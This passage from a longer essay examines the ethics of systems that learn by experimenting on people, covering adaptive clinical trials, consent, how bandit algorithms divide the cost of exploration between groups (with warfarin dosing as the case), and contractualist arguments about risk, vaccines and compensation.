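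Sim also reports Christopher Palmer's answer that nine-to-one odds are still better for a participant than one-to-one. This is true for a patient who joins when the odds favour the better treatment, but it may not be true for the whole trial, because uneven groups make the comparison less precise and the odds can shift towards the worse treatment.

Suppose a balanced trial needs 100 patients on each treatment. If outcomes vary equally on both treatments, a trial that gives one treatment to three times as many patients as the other needs groups of 200 and 67, or 267 patients in all, for the same precision. The number of patients on the worse treatment falls from 100 to 67 if the larger group gets the better treatment, but rises to 200 if the larger group gets the worse one. On average, the uneven trial puts more patients on the worse treatment if the larger group gets that treatment more than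 a quarter of the time.

Early results can easily favour the worse treatment. Suppose A saves 80 per cent of patients and B saves 60 per cent, and the urn starts with one ball for each. There is a 40 per cent chance that the first patient either dies on A or survives on B, which gives the second patient two-to-one odds of getting B. There is a 19 per cent chance that the third patient faces three-to-one odds of getting B. In most trials the odds would shift back towards A as results came in, so the average effect would usually be smaller than the 200-patient case suggests. The risk is greatest when the treatments are nearly equal, but a mistake then also does the least harm to each patient.

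Sim mentions two remedies, starting with a period of equal odds and limiting how far the odds can move. A balanced trial with a monitoring committee, like the British one, avoids the problem differently, by keeping the comparison as informative as possible and then stopping so that everyone afterwards can have the better treatment. The British trial still involved heavy losses, but more of them contributed to usable evidence.

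### Systems that learn from the people they decide about

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned that automated systems had begun to experiment autonomously on large numbers of people. They thought this was urgent because such systems were reaching health care and transport, services people cannot easily do without. The exploring algorithm that Li and colleagues tested on hiring records is a mild example. It works much like the Michigan urn, but it does not need an ethics board's approval or a committee to decide when it should stop.

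Equipoise suggests a limit on such systems. A lender that has never lent to people with a certain kind of record may be uncertain whether they would repay, and competent credit analysts might disagree about it. A lender that knows 60 per cent of them repay does not have this uncertainty, and on Liu and colleagues' figures it should expect the loans to lower the borrowers' average score.

But equipoise helps only the people the system experiments on. Every baby in the British trial got one of two treatments that respectable doctors recommended. When a firm interviews Ben instead of Ana to learn more about people like Ben, Ana gets no interview, and no expert doubts that she would be better off with one.

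The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to applying the medical rules. Under Articles 60 and 61, a company that tests a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market must normally get their informed consent. High-risk systems include ones that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide university admissions. The company must tell people how long the test will last, that they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask it to reverse or disregard a decision. Police tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the people involved. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these articles.

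These rules apply to tests done before a product is released. But an exploring algorithm keeps experimenting for as long as a firm uses it, and the consent rule probably does not cover this. Withdrawal is also harder to arrange when places are scarce, because reversing a decision for one applicant means taking a place from another.

### Substitutes for consent

A firm could announce that it gives some interviews partly to learn. The Harvard doctors worried that information would only distress parents who had no choice to make, but job applicants are unlikely to find such a notice cruel. They could complain, apply elsewhere or ask a regulator to investigate. The notice would not, however, allow them to refuse.

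A notice also has to mention the risks that matter, because two options that experts accept can still differ in ways a parent would want to know about. From 2004 to 2009, the American SUPPORT trial assigned about 1,300 extremely premature babies to higher or lower ranges of oxygen. In 2013 a federal regulator found that the consent form had failed to describe the risks of blindness, brain damage and death. Researchers disagreed about what they must disclose when comparing two accepted standards of care, and the regulator suspended action and issued draft guidance. It closed the case only in May 2025, in a letter published by HHS, the US health department.

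**Opting out.** Some British researchers have used an opt-out in a neonatal trial of two feeding practices, both already standard. *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process* notes that the trial carried minimal additional risk and that its findings may not apply elsewhere. Opting out would work reasonably well for a borrower or a patient whose choice mainly affects that person. In hiring it protects the wrong applicant, because Ben has no reason to opt out of an interview. Ana can avoid the loss only if the firm stops exploring with everybody else, which would give her a veto over Ben's chance.

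**Public approval.** Another possibility is to ask the public instead of each person, but many people dislike experiments as such. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes a 2019 paper by Meyer and colleagues, who ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone untested policy A or giving everyone untested policy B, but objected to a randomised comparison of the two, even when there was no reason to prefer either. An institution that needed public approval might therefore adopt a policy for everyone without testing it, and never learn that it was harmful. The ECMO trials are a harder case than most of these, because some doctors had a reason to prefer one treatment.

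In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues work out formally when a group should count as having consented to an option. They give three reasons for withholding collective consent: too few people accept the option, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. The third resembles Dworkin's condition that no other policy should offer a similar gain without a comparable disadvantage.

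One of their rules gives a minority a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than a certain share of the available options to it. For a quarter of the population, that share is three-quarters. If there are ten possible policies, 25 people out of 100 could block the two they all rank last. But a single person would have to prefer more than 99 per cent of the options to the one they object to, which is impossible with only ten. The veto depends on how many people object and how they rank the options, not on how much each person stands to lose. It would therefore give little protection to ten babies on conventional care, or to 18 displaced law school applicants among several hundred.

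**Reasonable expectation of benefit.** The Harvard trial does better by this test than its critics allowed. At the survival rates observed in the trial, a baby randomised there had about a 78 per cent chance of living, compared with 60 per cent if the neonatal unit had continued as before. Entering the trial therefore improved every baby's chances, including those of babies who later died on conventional care. The same defence applies to a borrower with a 75 per cent chance of repaying, but not to Ana, whose prospects fall when the firm starts exploring. It also depends on the alternative being no trial, and would be weak if the hospital could have offered ECMO to every baby.

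Rich and Katheria (2017), in *Waiver of Consent in a Trial Intervention Occurring at Birth*, surveyed 49 parents after their babies had been in a trial without prior consent, and 69 per cent felt positive or strongly positive about it. Only parents who chose to complete the survey were counted, and approval afterwards cannot show that parents who objected would have agreed beforehand.

These substitutes are most persuasive when the person who bears the risk can also expect to gain. They don't justify failing to ask for consent when the researchers could have asked. Bartlett's team took about three hours on average to start ECMO after the random draw, and in that time obtained consent from every family it approached. The doctors could have spoken to the other families too. Asking everyone may be impractical for a system that decides about thousands of people. Its designer then has to decide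 how to divide the burden between groups, and whether that burden can be justified to people who never agreed to it.

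## Warfarin doses and the cost of learning

Even if every patient agreed to join a system that learns by experiment, its designer would still have to decide which patients get the less promising options. Warfarin, a common blood thinner, is a good case for studying this. The right dose for one patient can be ten times the right dose for another. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little lets clots form. A system that learned from thousands of patients could predict doses better, but it would give some of them worse doses while it was learning.

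In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) ask how such a system should divide this loss between groups of patients, such as races or age groups. The groups share some options, so results from one group help the system choose for the others. A group's loss is its regret, meaning how much worse its members do than they would have done with their best options.

### Why the exploration falls on one group

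Their simplest example has two equally large groups, A and B. Everyone can take treatment 1, only A can take treatment 2, and only B can take treatment 3. The average benefits of treatments 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the average benefits of treatments 2 and 3 are already known, but the system still has to learn that treatment 1 is worse.

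In the long run, the number of patients who have to try treatment 1 is about

2 × ln(number of patients) / gap²

where the gap is the difference between treatment 1 and the best treatment the group can take. With 22,000 patients the logarithm is about 10.

- If the system learned from A alone, 80 patients would have to try treatment 1. Each would lose 0.5, a total of 40.
- If it learned from B alone, about 41 would have to try it. Each would lose 0.7, a total of 28.6.

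If the system pools the results, it still needs 80 of them, because the question is harder to settle for A, where the gap is smaller. Those 80 also settle it for B. Each result from A means a loss of 0.5 and each result from B a loss of 0.7, so the total loss is smallest when all 80 come from A. B then loses nothing, and A loses as much as it would have alone.

Nobody has to program the system to do this. An algorithm that ranks options by an upper confidence bound, as the exploring algorithm for hiring does, tries treatment 1 whenever an optimistic estimate of its benefit exceeds that of the patient's alternative. The estimate rises slowly while no new results come in. It reaches A's 0.5 before B's 0.7, so a patient from A tries the treatment, and the new result pushes the estimate down again. When Baek and Farias simulated 3,000 patients, B's loss hardly rose after the first 200.

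They prove that whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any algorithm that achieves the least total regret leaves that group with no gain from sharing. The most disadvantaged patients do the exploring because they have the least to lose by giving up their usual treatment. They are no worse off than if the hospital had treated them separately, so their complaint is that the other group takes the whole benefit of cooperating.

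### Bargaining over the gain

Baek and Farias divide the benefit using a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between two parties. They calculate each group's gain, which is the regret it would have had alone minus its regret in the shared system, and choose the division that maximizes the product of the gains. The product is zero if any group gains nothing, so the rule excludes the least-regret division.

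If *n* of the 80 results come from B, A gains 0.5*n* and B gains 28.6 − 0.7*n*.

| Division | Results from B | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total regret | 0 | 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 20.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 146 |
| Equal gains | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 23.8 | 142 |
| Equal numbers of results | 40 | 20 | 0.6 | 20.6 | 11 |

Taking equal numbers of results from each group removes almost all of B's gain, because B would have needed only 41 on its own, so the split is less fair than it looks. Under the Nash rule, each group in this example gets half of the most it could gain without making the other worse off than it would be alone. Moving one more result from A to B would raise A's gain by 4.9 per cent and cut B's by the same percentage. At any other division, some transfer would raise one group's gain by a larger percentage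 than it cut the other's.

The price of fairness is 14 per cent of the total gain, and the total loss rises from 40 to about 44. In the simulation of 3,000 patients, which used the same average benefits, the price was 6.5 per cent. Baek and Farias also generated random problems, and the median price was 7 per cent for three groups and 1.5 per cent for fifty. When they built the problems so that one group could learn from all the others, the median was between 33 and 52 per cent. The price can therefore be high when a few people can benefit from everyone else's exploration.

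Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions.

- No other division is better for one group and at least as good for the rest.
- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- Measuring one group's gains on a different scale does not change the division.
- Ruling out divisions that the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice.

Under the third condition, rescaling A's gains makes no difference, so the rule cannot take into account that a benefit matters more to A's patients because they are worse off. It protects A because A would otherwise gain nothing, and it would give B the same protection. A prioritarian would give A extra weight directly and would move results from A to B as long as a benefit to A counted more than 1.4 times as much as the same benefit to B.

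The rule also treats groups, rather than individuals, as the parties to the bargain. In the long-run formula a group's regret does not depend on its size, so the division would be the same if A were only 5 per cent of the patients. A's loss of about 30 would then be spread over 1,100 people and B's loss of 14 over 20,900, making the average loss per person about forty times as large in A. A designer who worries about individuals would have to correct for this.

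Baek and Farias acknowledge that other conditions lead to other rules. They also limit their question to the cost of learning. Even if everyone knew how good each treatment was, A's best option would still be worse than B's, and this rule would not change that.

### The warfarin results

The warfarin study uses the records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, including the dose that doctors eventually found right for each. Baek and Farias sorted the doses into three bands: low (under 3 milligrams a day), medium, and high (over 7). They described each patient by age, weight, two genes that affect the response to warfarin, and whether the patient was taking the drug amiodarone. The system succeeds when it picks the band that contains the patient's correct dose.

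The researchers fitted a model to the records, treated it as the truth, and calculated each group's long-run regret from it. No patient received a dose from the algorithm. The size of the regret figures depends on how much random variation they assumed, so only the comparisons are meaningful. The researchers label the three races A, B and C without naming them.

| Group | Regret if learning alone | Gain with least total regret | Gain with Nash bargaining |
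|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All races | 179.1 | 100.4 | 99.6 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| Both age groups | 242.8 | 68.0 | 64.1 |

When total regret is minimised, races A and B avoid more than 90 per cent of the regret they would have had alone, while C avoids only a tenth and bears 90 per cent of what remains. Nash bargaining more than triples C's gain, mostly by reducing B's, and the price of fairness is only 0.8 per cent. It gives C no further relief because that would raise B's regret by at least twice as much as it lowered C's. Nash bargaining changes the outcomes less for the age groups, and the price of fairness is higher, at about 6 per cent.

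Baek and Farias attribute the difference to what the system knows about each patient. The medical facts it uses don't include race, so patients of different races can have identical profiles, and a result from one applies directly to the other. Age is included, so nobody under 70 has the same profile as anybody over 70. The system can still use results from one age group to learn about the effects of weight or genes in the other, but less information carries over.

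The calculation treats every wrong dose band as equally bad, so giving a low dose to someone who needs a high one counts the same as giving them a medium dose, although the consequences may be much worse. An increase of 0.8 per cent in wrong doses could therefore mean a larger or smaller percentage increase in strokes and haemorrhages.

The Nash division also requires the system to use race in choosing doses. The least-regret system ignores race, so it treats two patients with the same profile alike. C bears most of the loss because its members more often have the profiles for which exploration adds the least regret. To reduce C's share, the system has to give more of the exploratory doses to B's patients, even to some whose age, weight and genes are the same as a C patient's. A doctor would find it hard to explain to one of these B patients that race was the reason. The legal problem resembles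 the one an employer faces if its software gives applicants different bonuses by race.

Leaving race out does not make the burden neutral, as the figures for C show. *Ethical Bandits*, a marketing paper on algorithms that choose which products to feature online, similarly finds that when places are limited, a complete ban on demographic data can lead a learning algorithm to disadvantage minority customers systematically. A hospital could compromise by recording race only to check who bears the loss, then changing how the system explores for everyone with a given medical profile. This would probably relieve C less than the Nash division does.

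### When one group's presence harms another

In Baek and Farias's first example, no group does worse by sharing than by learning alone. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that a minority can do worse when a majority joins the same system. In its example, a navigation app must learn which of two bridges is faster. Majority drivers, who can use only the top bridge, make 95,000 of 100,000 trips. Minority drivers make the other 5,000, of which 4,750 can use only the bottom bridge and about 250 can use either.

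Because the majority supplies so many results for the top bridge, an algorithm that favours uncertain options sends the 250 drivers over the bottom one. If the minority used the app alone, most results would come from the bottom bridge, and the algorithm would send those 250 over the top one. The majority's presence therefore leaves them worse off if the top bridge is faster and better off if the bottom one is.

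No algorithm can always achieve the better of the two outcomes. Raghavan and colleagues make the bridges so similar that even 100,000 trips are not enough to tell reliably which is faster, so a method that does well in one case must do badly in the other. The similarity also keeps the harm small, because the bridges differ by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 250 drivers together lose at most about 0.8, less than the value of one perfect trip. The loss grows only with the square root of the number of trips.

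Baek and Farias call the example somewhat pathological, because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the number of trips grows. If the difference is fixed and the number of trips keeps growing, the majority's presence can only help the minority in the long run. This is a fair reply for an app with millions of users, but it is less reassuring for a dosing system that treats a few hundred people with a rare gene, because there may never be enough of them for the long-run result to apply.

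Raghavan and colleagues also found that if people's characteristics vary enough, an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best will still try a wide range of options, because different ones look best for different people. In their model, the algorithm then does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority essentially disappears. A dosing system with varied patients might therefore need few deliberate experiments or none. The result doesn't carry over to hiring or lending, because of the selective labels problem.

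### Free riders

Group B in the first example is what economists call a free rider. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare a free rider with someone who learns only from their own experience. The independent learner's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of time. If group A's patients learned alone, their regret would be about 28 after 1,000 patients and 55 after a million. The free rider's regret eventually stops growing.

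Jung and colleagues give two examples of free riders: a diner who reads restaurant ratings and a drug company with access to its competitors' research findings. The free rider does not have to see how other people's choices turned out, because a restaurant that a sensible learner keeps going back to is probably the best one. This works only when everyone wants the same thing. Jung and colleagues prove that when people differ, the free rider has to know the other learners' characteristics as well as their results. They also show that this knowledge is enough if the others have tried every option often enough and the free rider's characteristics match a weighted combination of theirs, with no large weights.

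Free riding does not always wrong anyone. A diner who writes a review has no worse a meal because somebody else reads it. If treatment 1 had been the best one for group A, A's patients would have taken it anyway, and B would have learned about it without making them worse off. The objection to free riding is stronger when a hospital or a company decides who explores, because it could have chosen differently. Even then, the Nash rule permits some free riding. In the warfarin calculation, it leaves race A with no regret, since it requires only that every group gain something.

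### Early and late arrivals

Learning also affects people differently depending on when they arrive, and balancing races or age groups doesn't change that. In *Envious Explore and Exploit*, Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki (2025) measure the resulting envy, defined as the gap between two people's total benefits. In their main example, two people use an app every day to choose between two routes. Each day, each route has a random quality between 0 and 1 that stays the same all day. The app sends the first person along route 1. If that route's quality is at least a half, the app sends the second person the same way. Otherwise, it sends them along route 2.

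The first person can expect 0.5. The second can expect 0.625, because half the time they get a route already known to be good, worth 0.75 on average, and half the time an untested one, worth 0.5 on average. How much this difference matters over time depends on who goes first.

- If the same person always goes first, the gap grows by 0.125 a day and reaches about 37 after 300 days.
- If the order is random, the gap tends to grow with the square root of time, to about 5 after 300 days and 10 after 1,200.
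- If the app nudges whoever is ahead to go first, the expected gap stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of days.

Nudging the order does not reduce the total benefit, because the app still uses everything it learns. Ben-Porat and colleagues also tested a rule that sends the second person along the untested route only if the gap cannot then exceed 1. This rule keeps at least half of the benefit of learning, which is 0.125 a day for the pair. An app that always sent both people the same way would create no envy but would lose all of that benefit.

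Taking turns works for commuters because they travel repeatedly. Most warfarin patients need a starting dose only once, and the babies in the Michigan trial could not trade places with those who fell ill later and had better odds. When people face a decision only once, an institution can reduce the gap between early and later people by keeping the learning period short or by compensating those who came early.

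### Asking the public how to divide the loss

These rules equalise different things, such as gains, percentages of gains or running totals. *Signed Exposure* (2026) studies systems that direct attention to people who may be harmed by it, and finds that these systems can learn to equalise the burden between groups with negligible loss. It concludes that the important decision is which kind of equality to aim for. The warfarin figures for race also suggest this, and an algorithm cannot make that decision.

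Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, propose asking people. Their example is a public defender's office with a limited budget for free rides to court, whose clients can end up in jail if they miss a court date. Using 65,193 court dates from Santa Clara County in California, they calculated what would happen if the office gave rides to the clients with the largest expected benefit per dollar. With $50,000 a year, it would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse. Equal spending would remove this gap but pay for fewer rides, and more people might go to jail.

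A survey on how people would make this trade asked 297 Americans about an imaginary town with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, where the Black clients lived further away on average. Respondents chose among five budgets that differed in the number of court appearances and the split of the money. A large majority gave up some appearances to spend more on Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both preferred roughly equal spending, but opinions within each party varied widely.

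Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn such answers into a single score for each policy:

score = average benefit per client − weight × differences in spending between groups

The weight expresses how much benefit people would give up for more equal spending. In one simulation it was 0.0006 for each group. If the two groups were the same size, this would mean giving up about 1.2 court appearances per thousand clients to bring each group's average spending a dollar closer to the overall average. The algorithm maximises the score within the budget, even while it is still learning whom the rides help. With a weight of 0.004, one version spent $2.21 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average, compared with $3.36 less when it ignored equality.

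They argue that fixed rules of fairness go wrong because they ignore how much people must give up for equality in each situation. The Nash rule is less rigid than a demand for equal spending because it takes the size of each group's gain into account, but it gives the same answer however much the public cares about equality. A hospital could survey people to find out whether they think it is worth making the overall result 6 per cent worse to shift some of the loss from younger to older patients.

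The respondents said how money should be divided between other people, so Dworkin would have excluded their answers as external preferences, even though most respondents wanted to help the group that was getting less. Another public might want to help that group less. Even if a survey gives a policy democratic support, it may not give the people who bear the burden a reason to accept it.

The survey approach also sets no minimum for any group. If the public put little weight on equality, the best-scoring policy could leave one group worse off than if it had never joined the system. The Nash rule prevents this because it starts from what each group could have achieved alone. A hospital could combine the two by guaranteeing every group at least that much and asking the public, including patients who take warfarin, how to divide the remaining benefit.

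## The vaccine cases and justification to each person

Nash bargaining over warfarin doses guarantees something to every group, but it can still leave one member of a group badly off. Contractualists want a decision to be justified to each person separately. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) tests this idea on imaginary vaccine cases.

### Three vaccines

A virus will kill one million children unless the government produces a vaccine, and it can produce only one.

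| | What happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg paralysed for life | 0 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance that the vaccine fails and the child dies | 1,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, but the vaccine is certain to fail 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified by their genes | 1,000 |

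Frick thinks the government should prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 but Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Many people share these judgements. Ordinary childhood vaccination resembles Vaccine 2, because parents and doctors accept a tiny risk of fatal side effects to prevent diseases that are usually not fatal. Frick calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 luckless and those who die under Vaccine 3 doomed.

A utilitarian cannot explain the difference. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supposes that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 then produces a total of 8 million, and each of the others produces about 9.99 million. The utilitarian would prefer both of them to Vaccine 1 and be indifferent between the two.

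### Scanlon's contractualism

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, not because of how many others it affects. It is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. A contractualist therefore finds the strongest complaint that any one person has against each policy, and chooses the policy whose strongest complaint is weakest.

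In Scanlon's example, Jones is lying in a television transmitter room and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer would lose nearly as much as Jones, so a contractualist would rescue Jones however many millions are watching. If the audience were large enough, a utilitarian would have to let the match continue.

The same reasoning rules out Vaccine 3. A doomed child would lose a whole life under Vaccine 3, while each of the other 999,000 children would lose the use of a leg under Vaccine 1. Those 999,000 children cannot combine their complaints.

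### Comparing prospects or outcomes

Vaccine 2 is harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance which children will die. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects at the time of the choice. With Rüger's figures, a child called Ann can expect 8 from Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 from Vaccine 2, so a guardian who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. Frick points out that this is true of each of the million children. Whatever happens, the government can tell every family that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had, which it could not say if it had known that their child would die.

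Ex post contractualists compare outcomes instead. The chance that Vaccine 2 would fail no one is 0.999 to the millionth power, or less than 1 in 10^400. Some child would almost certainly die, losing far more than any child would under Vaccine 1, so they conclude that the government should choose Vaccine 1. Scanlon originally compared outcomes but later adopted the ex ante view, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

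The ex post view seems to forbid too much. If planes fly over houses for long enough, falling parts will eventually injure someone badly, and no passenger would lose as much by staying home. Building bridges raises the same problem.

The ex ante view has a different problem, which Rüger illustrates by changing Vaccine 3. Doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 for whom the vaccine will fail, but a computer crash destroys the results before anyone sees the names. On the available evidence, each child now has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so the ex ante contractualist must accept a vaccine that was unacceptable before the crash, even though the same 1,000 children would die in either case.

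In Rüger's other example, 26 hostages are in separate boxes. A villain will either shoot at the weakest box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring the people inside with flying glass and reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, a contractualist saves Zeta. If nobody knows who is in it, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante contractualist must then let the person in the weakest box die.

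With fewer than 20 people in the other boxes, saving the person in the weakest box gives everyone the better prospect, and with more than 20 it does not. The answer therefore depends on how many people are in the other boxes, although a larger number makes no one person's injury any worse. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating," but Rüger thinks it is exactly the adding up that contractualists meant to avoid.

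In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried generalizes the charge. People who consider only their own prospects, and have no reason to think their odds unusual, will choose roughly the policy with the greatest total benefit, so comparing prospects "proves too little". Comparing outcomes "proves too much", because anyone who could foresee being the victim would veto the policy.

Fried accepts that the ex ante view differs from adding up harms and benefits across people when they know that their risks are unequal, as they do with Vaccine 3. Fried thinks such cases are exceptional for bodily harm, because we usually lack the information to tell people's risks apart. Predictive software is designed to supply that information, so these cases may become common wherever institutions use it.

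### Ignorance and chance

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that the computer crash should make no difference, because the children's fate was already settled. "The child with the gene" has a complaint against certain death, even if nobody can name the child. Only real chance, not ignorance, should reduce a complaint.

Steuwer compares two ways of averting a disaster, each of which will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. The first releases a dust cloud that will kill the only resident with a certain genetic predisposition. The second uses a giant roulette wheel to pick the victim by pure chance. In each case, the alternative is that Bob Johnson, in Florida, loses a leg. Steuwer would let Bob lose his leg rather than release the dust, but would permit the wheel, because there is no fact about who will die until it spins.

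Another example shows how ignorance can mislead. A doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and must give both the same treatment without knowing who has which disease. Any treatment that suits one disease better than the other will favour one patient over the other. But if the doctor considers only that each has an even chance of either disease, the patients' interests seem to coincide.

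Steuwer's view deals well with the crash, but it makes the verdict on Vaccine 2 depend on biology that may not be understood. If unknown genes determine which children the vaccine will fail, the outcome for those children is already fixed, and Steuwer would have to treat Vaccine 2 like Vaccine 3. Frick thinks the source of the uncertainty makes no moral difference, and a family deciding whether to vaccinate a child would probably agree.

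Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, keeps the comparison of outcomes but also counts risk itself as a burden. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. Under Vaccine 1, each child can complain both of a paralysed leg and of a policy that made it certain. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain of the death and of having been exposed to a very small risk of it. If the complaint about risk is weighty enough, the government may choose Vaccine 2. Most people want this answer, but the argument comes close to counting the paralysis twice, and Suikkanen leaves open how much weight the risk should have.

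Suikkanen also describes an objection relevant to any system that experiments on people. Suppose the law allowed doctors to pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments, whether or not they agreed. Everyone's prospects might improve, since each person would probably benefit from the research and avoid the experiments. Frick replies that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to everyone when it happens, and that forcing an unwilling person into a laboratory can't be justified to that person. Vaccine 2 meets this requirement because nobody does anything further to the unlucky children after vaccinating them.

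By the same test, a lender would have to justify a harmful experimental loan to the borrower at the moment its software chose them, when their chance of repaying might be only 60 per cent. It could not defend the loan by saying that any customer might have received it.

### The claims of the many

Utilitarians reply that refusing to add up claims neglects people whose claims are just as serious. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) does not defend utilitarianism, but it gives an example that supports this reply. A lottery will kill 800 of the eight million people in New York, and we can save either those 800 or a Californian called Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so a contractualist who compares each person's prospects must save Ted. Francis finds this unacceptable, and the choice would be hard to justify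 to the families of the 800.

Frick admits the problem in a case about miners. Rescuing one trapped miner would use up money that could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3 to 1 per cent, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, who has the strongest individual claim. If there were 1,000 other miners, about 20 lives would be at stake, and Frick would let the trapped miner die. Frick concedes that contractualism needs help from other principles, such as concern for people's well-being in general.

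Francis answers that this concern must not lead us to prevent a huge number of headaches instead of a death. A rule that avoids this and still saves the 800 would make the contractualist part unnecessary for such cases. Rüger adds that a theory is difficult to test if its defenders can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Francis prefers partial aggregation, the view that many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be comparable to it. On this view, preventing a million people from each breaking a leg is more important than preventing one person from breaking both, but no number of headaches outweighs a death. Francis argues that even a tiny risk of death is comparable to certain death. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers would die, we should remove that risk instead of saving 100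 Texans from certain death, because that would save 800 lives on average.

Partial aggregation seems the most defensible of these views for the allocation cases too. The job one displaced applicant loses is comparable to the job each of several later applicants would gain, so the number of later applicants can count. If exploration deprives one person of a career and gives each of ten thousand managers only a slightly better shortlist, the managers' gains should not count against that loss.

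### Compensation for the people harmed

Another way to make a risky practice justifiable is to compensate those it harms. Rahul Kumar, an ex ante contractualist, holds that people on the ground cannot reasonably reject air travel if airlines take proper care and anyone injured has a claim to compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, agrees that those who gain from a risky practice should ensure its victims receive compensation, but doubts that ex ante contractualists can explain why.

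In the example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to a falling piece of an aircraft. Ten million people like Jeb live under flight paths, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of such an injury. The following two schemes would each cost $5 million on average.

- Each injured person receives $500,000, which Endörfer assumes is enough to make good the loss.
- Everyone at risk receives 50 cents, and the injured receive nothing more.

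The expected payment to each person at risk is 50 cents under either scheme, so someone who considers only that amount has no reason to prefer the first. If the second scheme paid a dollar, that person would prefer it, and Jeb would receive a dollar for losing his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

One reply is that people are cautious and would want the insurance. Endörfer answers that they would accept some amount of cash instead, perhaps $10,000 each. Paying them would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million, but a contractualist may not add up the payers' costs, and each payer's share might be small.

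The objection is weaker than it looks because ex ante contractualists compare prospects for well-being, not money. Money is worth more to a farmer who can no longer work than to one who can, so for the same $5 million, the insurance gives everybody a better prospect. But Endörfer is right that the ex ante view gives Jeb no claim of his own. If Jeb had accepted the cash beforehand, the view would entitle him only to whatever help people owe anyone in an emergency.

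Ex post contractualists can explain the payment directly. Once Jeb has full compensation, the people who would lose air travel under a government ban have the strongest complaint. Compensation also answers much of the criticism that the ex post view forbids ordinary activities. It doesn't help with harms that money cannot make up for, above all death, and Endörfer accepts that perhaps we should therefore not route planes over houses. Payment also doesn't justify every risk, since nobody may fire a gun at people's legs and then pay those who are hit.

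The two views agree when a ranking already identifies the person who will lose. In the example with ten applicants and three places, the displaced applicant needed £20,000 to be no worse off. Paying each of the ten £2,000 would leave that applicant £18,000 short, and they could complain about this both before and after the decision. The case for full compensation is therefore strongest when an institution knows whom it is displacing.

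### Scores and lotteries

A displaced applicant is more like a doomed child than a luckless one, because the score identifies the loser before the employer decides. The same is true of people who lose under the predicted-best rule, where an applicant just below the cut-off has no chance of the job, however small the difference in scores.

An employer cannot avoid this by not reading the scores. Frick would allow a government to use a vaccine without finding out whom it will fail, but only if finding out would cost too much, and an employer with a ranking already has the information. If it can use that information to protect the people most at risk, it should.

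A lottery among comparable applicants reduces the largest complaint any of them can make. Suppose the employer hires the top two applicants and draws lots for the third job among those ranked third, fourth and fifth, who would all value it equally. If it gave the job outright to one of them, each of the other two could object that a different choice would have given them the whole job. With a draw, each has a one-in-three chance, so nobody can complain of losing more than a two-thirds chance of the job. The employer's expected successes fall from 2.65 to about 2.60, half the loss from giving the job straight to the fifth-ranked applicant. The employer can also learn from the draw how applicants below its usual cut-off perform.

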